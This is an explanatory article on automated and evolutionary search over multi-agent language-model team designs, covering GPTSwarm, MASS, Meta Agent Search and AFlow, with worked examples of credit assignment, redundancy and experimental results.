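# Evolutionary search over whole multi-agent language-model systems

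## What is searched, and what it means to score a whole team

A language-model agent is a large language model that does one part of a task under its own standing instructions, often with tools such as a calculator or a web search. Several agents that pass messages to one another form a team, or multi-agent system. Engineers designed the first teams by hand, choosing the roles, writing the instructions (the prompts) and deciding which agents would read each agent's output. Since 2024, researchers have also built programs that search for teams. Each program proposes a complete team, runs it on a set of tasks, gives the whole team one score, and bases its next proposals on the teams that scored well. Many of these programs use methods from evolutionary computation, in which a program copies, varies and selects candidate solutions over many rounds.

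Take a small team that answers mathematics questions. Two agents, the solvers, each read the question and write a solution. A third agent, the verifier, reads the question and both solutions, checks the steps and gives the final answer. The full specification of this team is its design. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, write a design as

$$C = (G, \{A_i\}, V_{in}, V_{out})$$

where $G$ is a directed graph of message routes (the topology), and $A_i = (b_i, p_i, \Gamma_i)$ gives each member its underlying model, its prompt and its tools. $V_{in}$ lists the members that receive the question, and $V_{out}$ lists those whose output counts as the team's answer. In the mathematics team, $G$ has two arrows, one from each solver to the verifier. All three members receive the question, and only the verifier's output counts. The graph must have no cycles, so a verifier that returns a faulty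 solution to its author falls outside this definition, though other systems allow such loops.

In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a team's reusable template, or design, the graph the team actually follows on one question, and the trace, which records every step, output and cost. The distinction matters because a search usually keeps or drops designs, while most of the evidence about what a single member did is in the traces.

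### The three parts of a search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, gave the field its name and split any such search into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. (They use the word "agent" for the whole system, where most later work keeps it for one member.)

The search space is the set of designs that the program can express. A program that only rewrites prompts can change the verifier's instructions but cannot add a third solver. Even modest spaces are too large to test exhaustively. Suppose a team has three members, and each can use any of three models and any of ten prompts. Each member then has 30 options, which gives 27,000 ways to fill the team. Messages can be routed among three members in 25 different acyclic patterns, which brings the total to 675,000 designs. Running each design on 100 questions, with one call per member,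 would take about 200 million model calls.

The search algorithm is the rule for choosing which design to try next. It has to divide a limited budget between refining the best design so far and trying very different ones, because a search that only refines can get stuck on a mediocre type of team.

The evaluation function turns the runs of a design into a number, the team score. The simplest choice is the share of correct answers on a set of validation questions, with a separate test set that the search never touches. Some programs also charge for cost. In *EvoMAS*, Hu and colleagues use

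$$R = \text{Metrics} - \beta \cdot \text{Cost}, \qquad \text{Cost} = T + 1000\,L$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and $L$ is the running time in seconds, so one second of waiting costs as much as a thousand tokens. The constant $\beta$ sets how much cost counts against quality. The "Metrics" term comes from another language model that judges the results and the traces, because the method does not assume an answer key when it chooses a design. A team score can therefore be a count of right answers or a judge's opinion, and a weakness in the judge becomes a weakness in the selection.

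The cost charge lowers a team's score when a member's cost outweighs the accuracy it adds. If a second solver raises accuracy from 70% to 71% but its cost is charged at two points, the team scores higher without it. With no charge, a member that neither raises nor lowers accuracy leaves the score unchanged, so the search does not favor the smaller team.

### One turn of the cycle

The search usually begins with a few designs that people wrote, such as a lone solver and the team of two solvers and a verifier. A language model, called the designer model, reads the stored designs and their scores and writes a new design. It might change one part of an existing design (a mutation), for instance by telling the second solver to check its work in code, or combine the message routes of one design with the prompts of another (a crossover). The program then runs the new team on, say, 100 validation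 questions. If the team answers 74 correctly, the program stores the design in an archive with the score 0.74. These steps repeat until the budget runs out, and the program then returns the highest-scoring design.

Search programs differ in which designs they keep. Meta Agent Search, the algorithm in the 2024 paper, adds each new design to a growing archive. *GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) maintains a population of only five designs and attempts two new ones per generation. The five best of the old and new designs survive, and older designs win ties.

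The scores are noisy. For a team that answers about 74% of questions correctly, the standard error on 100 independent questions is around 4.4 percentage points, so a design that scores 74% may be no better than one that scores 72%. A search that picks the top of a long list of noisy scores will tend to pick a design whose score was raised by luck. Testing the winner on fresh questions corrects its reported accuracy, but the search may still have passed over a better design.

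This research is recent. Hu, Lu and Clune released their paper in August 2024, and in its case study GPT-4 designed systems that ran on GPT-3.5, two models that are now far behind the frontier. Existing methods searched over prompts or message graphs, and the paper proposed searching over entire systems written as code. By March 2026 Yue and colleagues had listed 39 papers that directly optimize agent workflows. *EvoMAS*, which applies mutation and crossover to whole team designs, appeared in February 2026 and *GRAFT* in November. Population methods are still uncommon, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) ranks them, together with tree search, as the least adopted mechanisms. The word "evolving" is also sometimes used loosely. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses no population or crossover. Its supervisor agent watches one team, diagnoses why it has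 stalled and reorganizes it. On a single GPU-programming task, the supervisor went through more than 100 team configurations.

### Selecting teams and selecting members

Selection by team score keeps or discards a whole design without judging its members separately. If the mathematics team with 74 correct answers survives a round, the program copies both solver prompts, the verifier's prompt, the choice of models and the routes. It copies the second solver's prompt even if that solver is usually wrong and the verifier has been ignoring it. The search also sometimes discards an excellent solver prompt because the team's verifier kept choosing the wrong solution.

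The designer model can see more than the score. In an example from *GRAFT*, two parent designs each solve 50% of a set of arithmetic puzzles but fail in different ways. Because the score doesn't capture this difference, Ebrahimi and colleagues also show the designer model samples of each parent's successes and failures. These samples improve the proposals, but a design's survival still depends on its aggregate score.

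The obvious alternative is to improve each agent on its own score, but individually good agents can make a poor team. One could mark each solver against the answer key, mark the verifier on how often it picks the right solution, and keep the best prompt for each role. This credits the right agent for an improvement, at least where someone can write a separate test for each job. But if both solvers are right on the same 70 questions out of 100, a verifier that can only choose between their solutions can get at most 70 right. Replacing the second solver with one that is right on only 50 questions, including 20 that the first solver misses, raises that maximum to 90. The replacement has a lower individual score, but the team score can still rise if the verifier is good enough at picking the right solution.

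Researchers who train a team's models instead of searching over designs face the same choice. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), most of the literature on multi-agent reinforcement learning treats a team reward as a weak signal for each agent and adds corrections that estimate individual contributions. *Avalon-M1* trains every agent on one collective reward without such corrections. A 2026 survey, also titled *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, lists the tension between rich feedback and credit assignment (working out which part deserves credit for a result) as one of the field's two structural tensions.

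Biologists studied this problem long before language models existed. In a mixed group, an individual that benefits from cooperation without cooperating does better than its cooperating neighbours, yet groups with many cooperators do better than groups with few. *The cancellation effect at the group level* treats these opposing pressures as the defining characteristic of a group selection model. The outcome for the members depends on which pressure is stronger.

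In evolutionary computation the engineer chooses the level of selection, so its effect can be tested. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, evolved simulated teams of ten foraging robots. One robot could push a small token home and earn a point for itself, but a large token needed at least two robots. In one experiment, the robots had different genomes and were selected individually. Each large token at first earned five points for each of the two robots that moved it, and the robots evolved to favour large tokens. At generation 300 the experimenters changed the reward to one point for every team member, whether or not it had helped. By generation 500 the robots were collecting a larger share of the small tokens than of the large ones, and the team's total had fallen. When Waibel and colleagues selected whole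 teams instead, the individual disadvantage of helping had no such effect, because outscoring teammates no longer brought any benefit.

In a task that needed no cooperation, however, mixed teams under team selection did worst of the four arrangements, because good teams could contain bad genomes and bad teams could contain good ones. This result applies only partly to language-model teams. The robot tasks offered no benefit from specialization, and the procedure assembled each new team from members of many successful teams, while a mutation of a language-model design normally leaves most of the team intact.

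### Three outcomes and how to test for them

Selection by team score can produce specialists, leave redundant members in place, and preserve members that benefit from the others' work without contributing. These outcomes can occur together in one team, and each needs its own test.

Members are specialized if they reliably do different jobs and the team scores worse when those jobs are swapped or merged. To test this, a researcher can first read the traces to check that the members behave differently. The researcher can then swap the prompts of a solver and the verifier, or give both jobs to one agent with the same total budget, and run the team again. If the score doesn't drop, the members did behave differently, but the team's score didn't depend on it. Two solvers with identical prompts are not specialized relative to each other, although each may be specialized relative to the verifier.

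A member is redundant if the current team scores just as well without it, which can be tested by deleting the member and rerunning the team. The change in score is the member's marginal contribution, and it depends on which other members are present. Suppose a verifier gets 50 questions right alone, 70 with either of two solvers, and 70 with both. Deleting either solver from the full team leaves the score unchanged, so each is redundant, but deleting both lowers it by 20 points. An idle member adds nothing to any combination. Removing members one at a time from the full team can't distinguish idle members from solvers like these.

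*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes free-riding as a failure under shared reward, in which one agent contributes negligibly and receives equal credit. In an evolutionary search, a member is credited by having its prompt copied into later designs. Testing for free-riding therefore requires the search history. An experimenter can trace one member's prompt through the archive, replace that member with a blank agent in each ancestor, and check whether the search would still have kept those designs. If so, the prompt spread because of the other members' contributions. A prompt can free-ride without any model trying to shirk. The two interchangeable solvers above are not clear free-riders, because either would be worth 20 points if the other were missing.

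All these tests become unreliable if the budget changes along with the team. Deleting a solver also removes the tokens it would have used, so a drop in the score might reflect the lost computation rather than the lost member. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a component "load-bearing" only if removing or altering it reproducibly harms performance while the budgets of calls and information stay matched. The requirement that the harm be reproducible also matters, given the size of the noise.

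None of the tests relies on a member's role name. A designer model can easily write "you are a meticulous verifier", but the agent may then solve the problem again instead of checking the answer. Yang and colleagues measured this in a team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. They define functional collapse as all three agents asserting their own final answers in the first cycle, which makes the team three solvers in a row. Role instructions largely prevented this collapse. But when the researchers deleted the instructions and gave all three agents the same prompt, the accuracy of the first submitted answer did not fall. For first answers, then, the team met only half of the definition of specialization, because the members did different work but this did not improve the team's accuracy.

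Job titles alone seem to have even less effect. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, gave single agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, labels such as "data scientist" or "engineer". On a classification task with Yelp data, the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 41.9 with or without a label, whichever label was used. Adding an expert's procedure to the prompt raised the score to 96 without a label and 100 with one. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) found across 208 runs that agents in groups of different models developed distinct patterns of behaviour without assigned roles, and did so to a much greater degree than agents in groups built from a single model.

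## Learning which agents should pass messages to which

One early kind of automatic search learned only which agents should pass messages to which. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave every possible link between agents a probability, assembled teams by drawing links at random, and adjusted the probabilities according to the teams' scores. This link search selects by team score but keeps no archive and uses neither mutation nor crossover. Its mathematics is simple enough to work out exactly how the team score affects one small part of a team.

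### A graph with uncertain links

An agent in GPTSwarm is itself a small graph. Each node performs one operation, such as calling a language model or searching the web, and receives the question and the outputs of the nodes that point to it. In symbols, an agent is $(N, E, F, o)$, where $N$ is the set of nodes, $E$ the set of arrows between them, $F$ the operations they perform, and $o$ the node whose output is the agent's answer.

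Zhuge and colleagues call a composite graph of several agents a swarm. It contains each agent's nodes and arrows, plus links from operations in one agent to operations in another. A final node combines the answers, for example by majority vote. The link search selects which links between agents to include, without changing the agents' internal structure.

Even this restricted space is large. Six agents that each make a single model call have 30 possible links among themselves and six more to the final vote. Each of the 36 links can be present or absent, which gives about 69 billion patterns, though many of them contain loops. Instead of listing these patterns, GPTSwarm gives each link a probability, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_{36}$. To sample a graph, the program starts with unconnected agents and goes through the possible links one at a time. It skips any link that would close a loop. For instance,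 once the first solver sends to the second, the second can no longer send to the first. If link $i$ would not close a loop, the program adds it with probability $\theta_i$.

The aim is to find the probabilities that give the highest average team score:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{G \sim D_\theta}[u(G)]$$

Here $D_\theta$ is the distribution of graphs that the probabilities produce, and $u(G)$ is the team score of graph $G$. The program can't calculate the slope of this average directly, because a language model's text output has no derivative. It estimates the slope with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992 that needs only the scores of sampled runs:

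$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{G \sim D_\theta}[u(G)] \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{u}(G_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_i)$$

$M$ is the number of graphs drawn, $\hat{u}(G_i)$ is the measured score of the $i$-th graph, and $p_\theta(G_i)$ is the probability of drawing that graph. The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_i)$ is the direction in which to move the probabilities to make that graph more likely. Each sampled graph therefore shifts the probabilities toward its own links, and a higher score shifts them further. The program takes a small step in the average direction, draws new graphs and repeats.

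### One link worked by hand

Take a single link from a solver to a verifier and hold the rest of the team fixed. Suppose the expected score is 0.8 with the link and 0.6 without it. If the program includes the link with probability $\theta$, the expected score is

$$0.8\,\theta + 0.6\,(1 - \theta) = 0.6 + 0.2\,\theta$$

so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 0.2. This is simply the difference that the link makes to the team.

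The program doesn't know the 0.8 and the 0.6. It sees only individual runs, which in the simplest case score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At $\theta = 0.5$, the derivative of the log-probability is $1/\theta = 2$ when the link is present and $-1/(1-\theta) = -2$ when it is absent. A run then has four possible results:

| Link | Answer | Probability | Estimated derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
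| present | right | 0.40 | +2 |
| present | wrong | 0.10 | 0 |
| absent | right | 0.30 | −2 |
| absent | wrong | 0.20 | 0 |

The average is 0.40 × 2 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.2, as it should be, but the individual estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the program averages the estimates from four graphs per step, about 29% of its steps lower the probability of this useful link.

Suppose the expected score is 0.7 with or without the link. Upward and downward pushes on the link's probability are then equally likely, at 0.35 each, so the expected derivative is zero and only sampling noise moves the link's probability. Because GPTSwarm's objective has no cost penalty, a useless link can finish training with a high probability by chance.

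A link's derivative also depends on the other links. The verifier in the earlier example got 50% of questions right alone and 70% with either of two solvers or with both. The derivative for the first solver's link is $0.2\,(1-\theta_2)$, where $\theta_2$ is the probability of the second solver's link. This is 0.1 when $\theta_2$ is 0.5, but only 0.01 when $\theta_2$ is 0.95. If one link's probability becomes high by chance, the other link's derivative only weakly favors raising its probability, and doesn't favor lowering it.

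Subtracting a constant from every score makes the estimates less noisy without changing their average. Zhuge and colleagues subtracted 0.4 in one of their experiments. In the worked example, subtracting 0.7 would cut the standard deviation from about 1.7 to 0.9.

Cang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Graph-GRPO* that REINFORCE gives every link in a successful graph the same credit, including redundant links that they call "freeloader" edges. This is true within a single batch. If four sampled teams all solve an easy question and three of them happen to include a useless link, the estimate for that link is +1. Over many batches the error cancels, because successful graphs without the link lower its estimate. So the problem is noise more than a systematic reward for useless links.

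The remedy is to draw 16 graphs for the same question and calculate, for each link, how often the graphs containing it succeed. The program then rewards links that do better than the average link, and makes essentially no change if all 16 graphs succeed. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average score over three benchmarks was 92.5% with link-by-link credit and 90.7% when all links in a graph shared the same credit. Sixteen graphs still give a noisy estimate. If a link appears in eight of them and the true success rate is 70%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 16 points.

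### The 2024 experiments

Zhuge and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the experimental designs are still informative.

In the first experiment, half of the agents in each team answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the other half were told to answer with a lie. The teams had two, six, ten or fourteen agents. A majority vote gave the final answer, so no further model could catch the lies. Every link started with a probability of 0.5, and training took 200 steps with four graphs per step. On 153 questions, the optimized teams scored about as well as one truthful agent, but no better. The team of six scored 83.0%.

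A team score alone was therefore enough to neutralize members that did a lot of harm. This case is easy for REINFORCE because a liar's link to the vote has a large negative derivative that stands out from the noise. DyLAN, an older method that scores each agent and removes the lowest-scoring ones, reached 83.7% in the same setting, a difference of one question out of 153. Optimization cost $106 with DyLAN and $5 with GPTSwarm. Zhuge and colleagues attribute part of the cost gap to DyLAN's more elaborate debate procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring agents individually.

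Several truthful agents did no better than one, which Zhuge and colleagues attribute to the agents all having the same prompt. A vote among copies of an agent can't correct mistakes that they all make. Shared mistakes were likely in this setup because each agent replied with only a letter and the model ran at a low temperature, which leaves little randomness in the output.

They then got a gain by building a team of seven agents with different assigned roles, drawn from a list that included botanist, pilot and sommelier. After link optimization, this team beat the single agent by 2.1 percentage points (plus or minus 1.1) over five training runs, or about three of the 153 questions. The team also differed from the single agent in having varied roles, seven model calls instead of one, and learned links, so the result is weak evidence that the roles themselves helped. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour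 later found that job titles alone did not help single agents. Different titles might still make seven agents' errors varied enough for a vote to help, but testing that would require a control team of seven agents without titles.

The third experiment used the same 20 small crosswords for training and evaluation. The team of agents combined three known problem-solving methods. One agent branched over candidate words (Tree of Thoughts), one criticized its first attempt and tried again (Reflexion), and one worked through three steps (chain of thought). The score was the share of correct words in the best solution the team returned. Each link started with a probability of 0.1, and training took ten steps with 20 graphs per step.

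| Crossword team (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | Share of words correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate agents, best result counted | 0.320 | 0.042 |
| Random links, probability 0.1 | 0.465 | 0.051 |
| Random links, probability 0.125 | 0.510 | 0.055 |
| Learned link probabilities | 0.575 | 0.028 |

The third row is a control. The learned graphs had more links than the initial ones, which can mean more computation, so Zhuge and colleagues also tested random graphs with the same average number of links (about 33). They attribute the remaining difference between the learned and random graphs to factors other than link density, but that difference is 0.065, barely more than its standard error of 0.062. Most of the improvement over the separate agents came from connecting them at all. One set of learned probabilities carried over to GPT-4-Turbo, where the team of agents scored 0.800 and Tree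 of Thoughts alone scored 0.668.

### Links or prompts

Zhou, Wan and colleagues asked in *Multi-Agent Design* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) how much the arrangement of a team matters compared with its prompts. Their program, Multi-Agent System Search (MASS), searches over both in three stages.

1. MASS first improves the prompt of a single agent by trying different instructions and worked examples. It then does the same inside small standard groups, such as a solver with a critic, or two solvers with a debater. For each group it records the ratio of the group's score to the single agent's score.
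2. It assembles ten larger teams, with at most ten agents each, and favours the kinds of group that had the best ratios. A fixed rule connects the groups, so the program chooses how many agents work in parallel and how many rounds of criticism or debate they go through, but it doesn't learn individual links. The team with the best validation score wins.
3. It rewrites the winning team's prompts together, using the team score, so that each agent's instructions suit what the others send it.

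With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, the starting agent averaged 63.5 over eight tasks, and optimizing that single agent's prompts raised the average to 68.0. The best small group from the first stage averaged 74.2. The search over larger arrangements added about three points, bringing the average to 77.3, and the final team reached 78.8. The biggest gain, from 68.0 to 74.2, also includes the move from one agent to several and, for some coding tasks, the ability to run code, so it isn't due to prompts alone.

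Zhou and colleagues also ran GPTSwarm on two of the tasks. It scored 76.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 85.0% on HumanEval, a programming test. MASS scored 84.7% and 91.7%. They concluded that link optimization mainly saved computation, by thinning out a fully connected graph, while better prompts did more to raise the scores. The two programs differ in more than their prompts, so this comparison can't settle the matter alone. The crossword team points the same way, however. When Zhuge and colleagues kept its learned links and added worked examples to its prompts, its score rose from 0.575 to 0.668, a larger gain than learning had produced over random links of equal number. (The worked examples came from the same 20 puzzles, which may have flattered the result.)

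MASS also limits the claim that identically prompted agents add nothing, because unspecialized copies of an agent can be useful. Its best design for MATH ran nine solvers in parallel and took a vote, with no critics or debate. Before any prompt optimization, a majority vote over nine answers to the same prompt scored 77.3% on MATH, against 71.7% for a single answer. These runs used a higher temperature than the MMLU experiment, and the solvers wrote out their reasoning, so their mistakes could differ more.

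More recent evidence casts doubt on the saving in computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, retested GPTSwarm and four methods that prune teams, including AgentPrune and AgentDropout. They gave all five the same agents, prompts and small models (4 to 8 billion parameters), and tried five starting topologies on each of four benchmarks. GPTSwarm lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on average, but nearly all of this came from one case. In a chain of six agents solving school mathematics problems, it removed links at a point that every message had to pass, and accuracy fell by 86 points. In the other 19 cases, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.4 points. GPTSwarm reduced total prompt length over the four benchmarks by only about 1% when the starting graph was fully connected, which is where the savings should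 be largest.

The starting probabilities may explain part of the disagreement with Zhou and colleagues. GPTSwarm's released code starts every link at 0.5, which leaves out about half of the possible links before any learning. Zhang and colleagues started the links of the given graph at 0.9. If that accounts for the difference, the sparser graphs resulted more from the starting values than from the team score, as one would expect when the objective doesn't penalize links.

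With newer models, learned links don't reliably beat simply connecting every agent to every other. *HieraMAS* (Yao, Li and Shen, 2026) tested teams built on GPT-5-Mini and Qwen3-80B on programming, mathematics and general knowledge. A fully connected team with no training averaged 92.8%, while G-Designer, which trains a neural network to choose the links for each question, averaged 90.7%.

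## Having a language model write whole systems as code

Code can express changes that a search over links alone can't make, such as adding a member, rewriting a prompt or stopping a round of criticism once the critic accepts the answer. Hu, Lu and Clune therefore had the designer model write each team as a Python program, arguing that a general-purpose programming language can describe any team. They also expected language models to search well in this space, because they are trained on so much code.

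### A team as one function

The designer model doesn't have to start from nothing. A framework of fewer than 100 lines handles routine work such as sending a prompt to a model and reading the reply. The designer model writes a single function, `forward`, which takes the question and returns the team's answer. In this framework, the team of two solvers and a verifier looks roughly like this:

```python
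def forward(self, taskInfo):
    solver_1 = FM_Module(['thinking', 'answer'], 'Solver 1')
    solver_2 = FM_Module(['thinking', 'answer'], 'Solver 2')
    verifier = FM_Module(['thinking', 'answer'], 'Verifier')

    solve = 'Reason step by step and solve the problem.'
    t1, a1 = solver_1([taskInfo], solve)
    t2, a2 = solver_2([taskInfo], solve)

    check = 'Check both solutions and give the final answer.'
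    thinking, answer = verifier([taskInfo, t1, a1, t2, a2], check)
    return answer
```

Each `FM_Module` is a member, the quoted instructions are prompts, and the lists passed to each member are the message routes. A few more lines would add a loop that returns a faulty solution to the member that wrote it. The function can also do some work in ordinary code, such as discarding every solution that fails a test.

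### How Meta Agent Search works

1. The program fills an archive with hand-made designs and their scores. For mathematics, reading and science there were seven, including a single agent that reasons step by step, a vote over five such answers, an agent that criticizes and revises its own answer, and a debate.
2. The designer model reads the whole archive and proposes a new design. Its prompt asks for "interestingly new agents" and encourages it to borrow from academic papers. It replies with its reasoning, a name for the design and the code.
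3. The designer model reviews its proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it isn't novel enough, and looks for mistakes. In the second it checks the code against a list of common errors.
4. The program runs the design on validation questions. If the code crashes, the designer model sees the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times.
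5. The program adds the design and its score to the archive and starts again. A search lasts 25 or 30 rounds.

The search has no rule for choosing parents from this archive. The team score matters only because the designer model can favour ideas from high-scoring designs and the experimenters select the best designs at the end. The designer model is given code and scores but no records of individual runs, so it has no evidence about which team member helped. Hu and colleagues list giving it such records as future work.

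In the 2024 experiments a version of GPT-4 designed the teams and GPT-3.5 ran them.

| Task | Best hand-made design | Meta Agent Search | Same search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| General knowledge (% correct) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Graduate-level science (% correct) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

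The gains in mathematics and reading were large. The other two were about the size of the error margins (around 3 points either way), which account only for the sampling of test questions and not for the luck of a particular search. Luck seems to matter a good deal, since the last column shows that the mathematics search did 14 points better without the seven examples than with them. Hu and colleagues suggest that the empty archive encouraged broader exploration. But El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, later ran the seeded procedure three times with the same kinds of model, and the winning designs averaged 41.2% on mathematics, against 38.4% for the best hand-made design. That is a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 14 in the original search.

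### How the best ARC design came together

Hu and colleagues examined one search in detail, using ARC, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The teams had to write the rule as code, which the framework could test on the example pairs. To keep the task manageable, Hu and colleagues used only grids of at most five by five cells. They used 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing.

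In iteration 3 the designer model wrote a team in which several solvers propose answers, the team refines them, and a final step combines the best. Many later designs reused this pattern. The designer model added feedback from diverse sources in iteration 5, experts that judge separate traits such as efficiency in iteration 11, and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. None of these three ideas raised the score much when it first appeared, but the best design combined them all. Hu and colleagues compare this combination to crossover.

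In the resulting team, five solvers each write a program, and the code drops any program that fails every example. For each survivor, one critic imitates a human reviewer and three experts comment on efficiency, readability and simplicity. Another member then revises the program three times, and a last model call reads the three best programs and writes the final one. This takes up to 41 model calls per puzzle. The team solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, while the best hand-made design, a vote over five answers, solved 8.0%.

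If the program ran as Hu and colleagues printed it, two of these members could not have contributed. The line that creates the experts passes "Efficiency Expert" and the other titles as names and leaves each expert's role at the default, "helpful assistant". The code then stores each expert's comments under its role. Since all three experts share a role, each set of comments overwrites the one before, and only the third remains. The first two experts are idle in the strict sense, because no other member receives their output, yet they use up to ten of the 41 calls.

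The code also garbles the surviving feedback before passing it to the member that revises the programs. To avoid repetition, it splits the feedback into single words, deletes the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order. The design still had the best score of its search. The fault didn't show in the team score because the search never ran the same design without the two experts and didn't lower the score for their calls.

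The design's advantage also depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 38.7% of the puzzles, about the same as a hand-made agent that revises its own answer (39.3%). Another design from the same search, with simpler feedback and more revision, solved 48.3%. Hu and colleagues infer that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging answers and needed the elaborate feedback, but that stronger models did not need it.

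### AFlow: a tree of edits

In *AFlow*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) also search over code, but they store past designs in a tree instead of a growing list, which they argue gives the designer model poor guidance. Each node is a complete team, and each branch is one edit. The search is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that divide effort between promising branches and less explored ones.

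AFlow keeps the underlying model and its settings fixed and searches over prompts and code. It gives the designer model ready-made groups of calls, called operators, for common patterns such as voting, reviewing and revising, or testing code. Before the search begins, AFlow runs a blank template five times on the validation data and keeps the questions on which the score varies most. Questions that every design gets right or wrong would cost money without showing which designs are better.

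Each round then has four steps.

**Choosing a parent.** The candidates are the highest-scoring teams so far plus the blank template. With $n$ candidates, the program picks team $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $s_i$ is the team's score and $s_{\max}$ the best score. The first term treats all candidates equally, and the second favours high scorers. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first term supplies a fifth of the probability. The constant $\alpha = 0.4$ sets how steeply the second term falls with the score.

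Suppose the candidates score 80, 78, 75 and 60, with 60 for the blank template. The program picks them with probabilities of about 55%, 28%, 12% and 5%. The template always keeps at least its share of the first term, so the search can start afresh at any time. The probabilities depend on the units of the scores. If the same scores were written as 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.60, all four probabilities would lie between 24% and 26%, and the scores would hardly affect the choice.

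The designer model receives the parent system's code, a list of all earlier edits to that parent with their effects, and logs of the team's answers alongside the correct ones. It then makes one change to the code, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt.

**Running it.** The program runs the new team five times on the validation questions and records the mean and spread of its scores.

The search stores the edit with the parent, marks it as a success or a failure, and makes the new team available as a future parent. It ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores stop improving.

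In AFlow, a new team differs from its parent by one edit, so the difference between their scores estimates how much the edit helps or hurts that team. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, the fifth round added a reviewer that changed answers without further reasoning. Accuracy fell, and the reviewer was not among the edits that led to the best team. A reviewer that did not affect the score would have been harder to eliminate. Meta Agent Search cannot isolate the effect of an edit this way, because a new design can differ from every earlier one in many ways.

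Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the designer model and GPT-4o-mini to run the teams. Over six benchmarks, AFlow's teams averaged 80.3%, compared with 76.0% for a vote over five answers. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2%, which was lower than a single direct call (72.8%). The operators added little on the school mathematics problems, where AFlow scored 93.5% with them and 93.1% without. In the run without them, the designer model invented a form of voting by itself.

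AFlow did not keep its lead over Meta Agent Search in a later comparison. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both programs on five mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the designer model. Meta Agent Search scored 54.2% to AFlow's 52.5% when the teams ran on GPT-4o-mini, and 67.1% to 66.3% when they ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. AFlow also scored slightly below a hand-made debate both times. The benchmarks and designer model differed from those in the AFlow paper, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, but the original 13-point gap can't be attributed to the tree search alone.

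### Whether earlier designs help the designer model

Meta Agent Search is based on the idea that a designer model learns from its archive of past designs. El and colleagues tested this by changing only which of those designs the model sees. They compared three rules for selecting them, running three searches per task under each rule, with 30 new designs per search.

- Under the *cumulative* rule, the designer model sees every earlier design and its score, as in Meta Agent Search.
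- Under the *parallel* rule, it sees only the seven hand-made designs, so it never learns what it has already tried.
- Under the *evolutionary* rule, it sees the seven highest-scoring designs so far, whether hand-made or new.

For each search, El and colleagues took the design with the best score on the training questions and tested it on fresh ones.

| Test score | Best hand-made | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
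|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The cumulative rule, which shows the model all of its earlier work, gave worse results than the parallel rule, which shows it none. Nearly three-quarters of that gap comes from mathematics, but the parallel rule was ahead on all four tasks. The evolutionary rule also beat the cumulative rule on average. It did not beat the parallel rule, but their averages differed by only 0.7 points. That is too little to rank the two, because each task had only three searches and their results sometimes differed by many points.

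The training scores help explain why selecting parents did not produce better winners. The 15 best designs of each search averaged 53.1 under the evolutionary rule and 51.2 under the parallel rule, so copying from high scorers raised the quality of a typical design. But a search returns only its best design, and those averaged 60.3 and 60.0. The best design's score depends on how much the designs vary as well as on their average quality.

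The evolutionary rule reduced variety among the designs. El and colleagues measured how closely the designs' results on the training questions matched. Designs from evolutionary searches were generally the most alike, and those from cumulative searches were the least alike.

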